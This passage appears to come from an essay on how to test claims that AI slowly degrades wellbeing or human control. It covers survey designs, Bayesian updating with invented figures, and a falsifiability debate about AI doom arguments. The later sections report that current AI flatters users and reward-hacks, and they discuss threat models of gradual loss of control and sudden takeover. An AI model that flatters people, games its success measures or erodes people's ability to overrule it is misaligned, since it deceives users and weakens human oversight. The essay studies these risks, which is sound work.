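| People exposed to AI, compared with similar people who are not | Slightly less satisfied | Equally satisfied | Slightly more satisfied |
| Sudden removal of AI | Satisfaction rises | Little change | Satisfaction falls |
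| Health, income and friendships | Worse | Same | Better |

Adding even one of these measures can change the probabilities a lot. Suppose the flat trend has left the probabilities of harm, no change and gain at 32%, 36% and 32%, and a survey then finds that people rate their lives five years ago above their lives today. If the chance of that result is 0.6 under harm, 0.2 under no change and 0.1 under gain (again invented figures), the probability of harm rises to 65% and the probability of gain falls to 11%.

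Sharp falls in wellbeing are informative because people's standards have no time to adjust, but the cause may still be unclear. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect of a technology as well as to what it does, much as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore lower satisfaction before AI did any damage. That would be a harm, but not evidence that AI systems were already pursuing the wrong goals.

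Comparing exposed and unexposed groups requires more data than comparing two national averages, because the researcher has to estimate a change in each group. With a new sample of 1,000 people in each group at each date, the standard error of the difference between those changes would be about 0.12 points. Following the same people over time would reduce it to about 0.09 if their answers at the two dates had a correlation of 0.5.

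Researchers should also choose their measure of exposure before they see the results, since the German study of workers reached different conclusions with different measures. Where possible, they could introduce AI to whole towns or firms in random order. This would capture some of the effects people have on their neighbours and colleagues, though not a harm that reaches everyone equally.

Removing AI could reveal a change that was too gradual to show up as it happened. In the earlier example of adaptation, a gain of 2 units a year for 20 years never raised satisfaction by more than 4 units. If removing AI then took away all 40 units at once, people's satisfaction would drop to 38 below where it began, because they would still have the standards they formed when life was better. If people had instead gradually lost 40 units because of AI, and removing it restored them all at once, their satisfaction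 would jump to 38 above where it began.

Researchers could test this by paying a random group of people to stop using AI, or by studying a long outage. They would need to follow people for months, because someone who gives up a habit may feel worse at first even if the habit was bad for them. Both methods would miss harms that removing AI does not undo, such as lost skills or friendships.

### Whether anyone can test the slow-failure story

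Critics often complain that no evidence could count against arguments for AI risk. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, though they don't expect proof that a superintelligent AI already exists. They give the example of a colleague who brings cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that possibility is no reason to believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

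The charge concerns a sudden takeover rather than slow failure, but it also fits anyone who uses adaptation to explain away every reassuring survey. Steady satisfaction could hide a slow disaster, just as the cookies could hide poison. The charge applies equally to someone who insists that AI is making life much better and that people are too used to the improvement to notice.

A more careful account of gradual failure is falsifiable because it concerns things other than average satisfaction. If people's circumstances are getting worse, measures of health, income or friendship should show it. If people are losing control, they should find it harder to predict what AI systems will do, or to reject or reverse their decisions. Researchers may struggle to measure these things, which would make the account hard to test but still falsifiable.

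Existing systems also provide some evidence for slow failure. Barnett and colleagues themselves consider flattery and reward hacking, in which a system exploits a faulty measure of success, among the most plausible future risks because today's AI already does both. Christiano's account begins with much the same problem.

Christiano's claim that people will eventually be unable to repair the measures is harder to test. He expects repairs to succeed at first, so early successes don't refute it. Barnett and colleagues see early successes as a reason to expect more. They argue that developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. If Christiano is right, however, serious faults should at some point take longer to find and fix, or come back more often after developers think they have fixed them.

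Tests of whether people can still overrule AI systems could give results within months, soon enough to help even if the slow phase lasted only about a year.

Someone who believes in gradual AI failure could write down two forecasts now. The first is that people who review AI decisions will catch fewer planted errors in 2031 than in 2026. The second is that in 2031, workers in the jobs most exposed to AI will rate their 2026 lives higher than their current ones, even after a correction for memory error. If both forecasts turned out wrong, that person should become less confident in gradual failure, even if average satisfaction had not changed.
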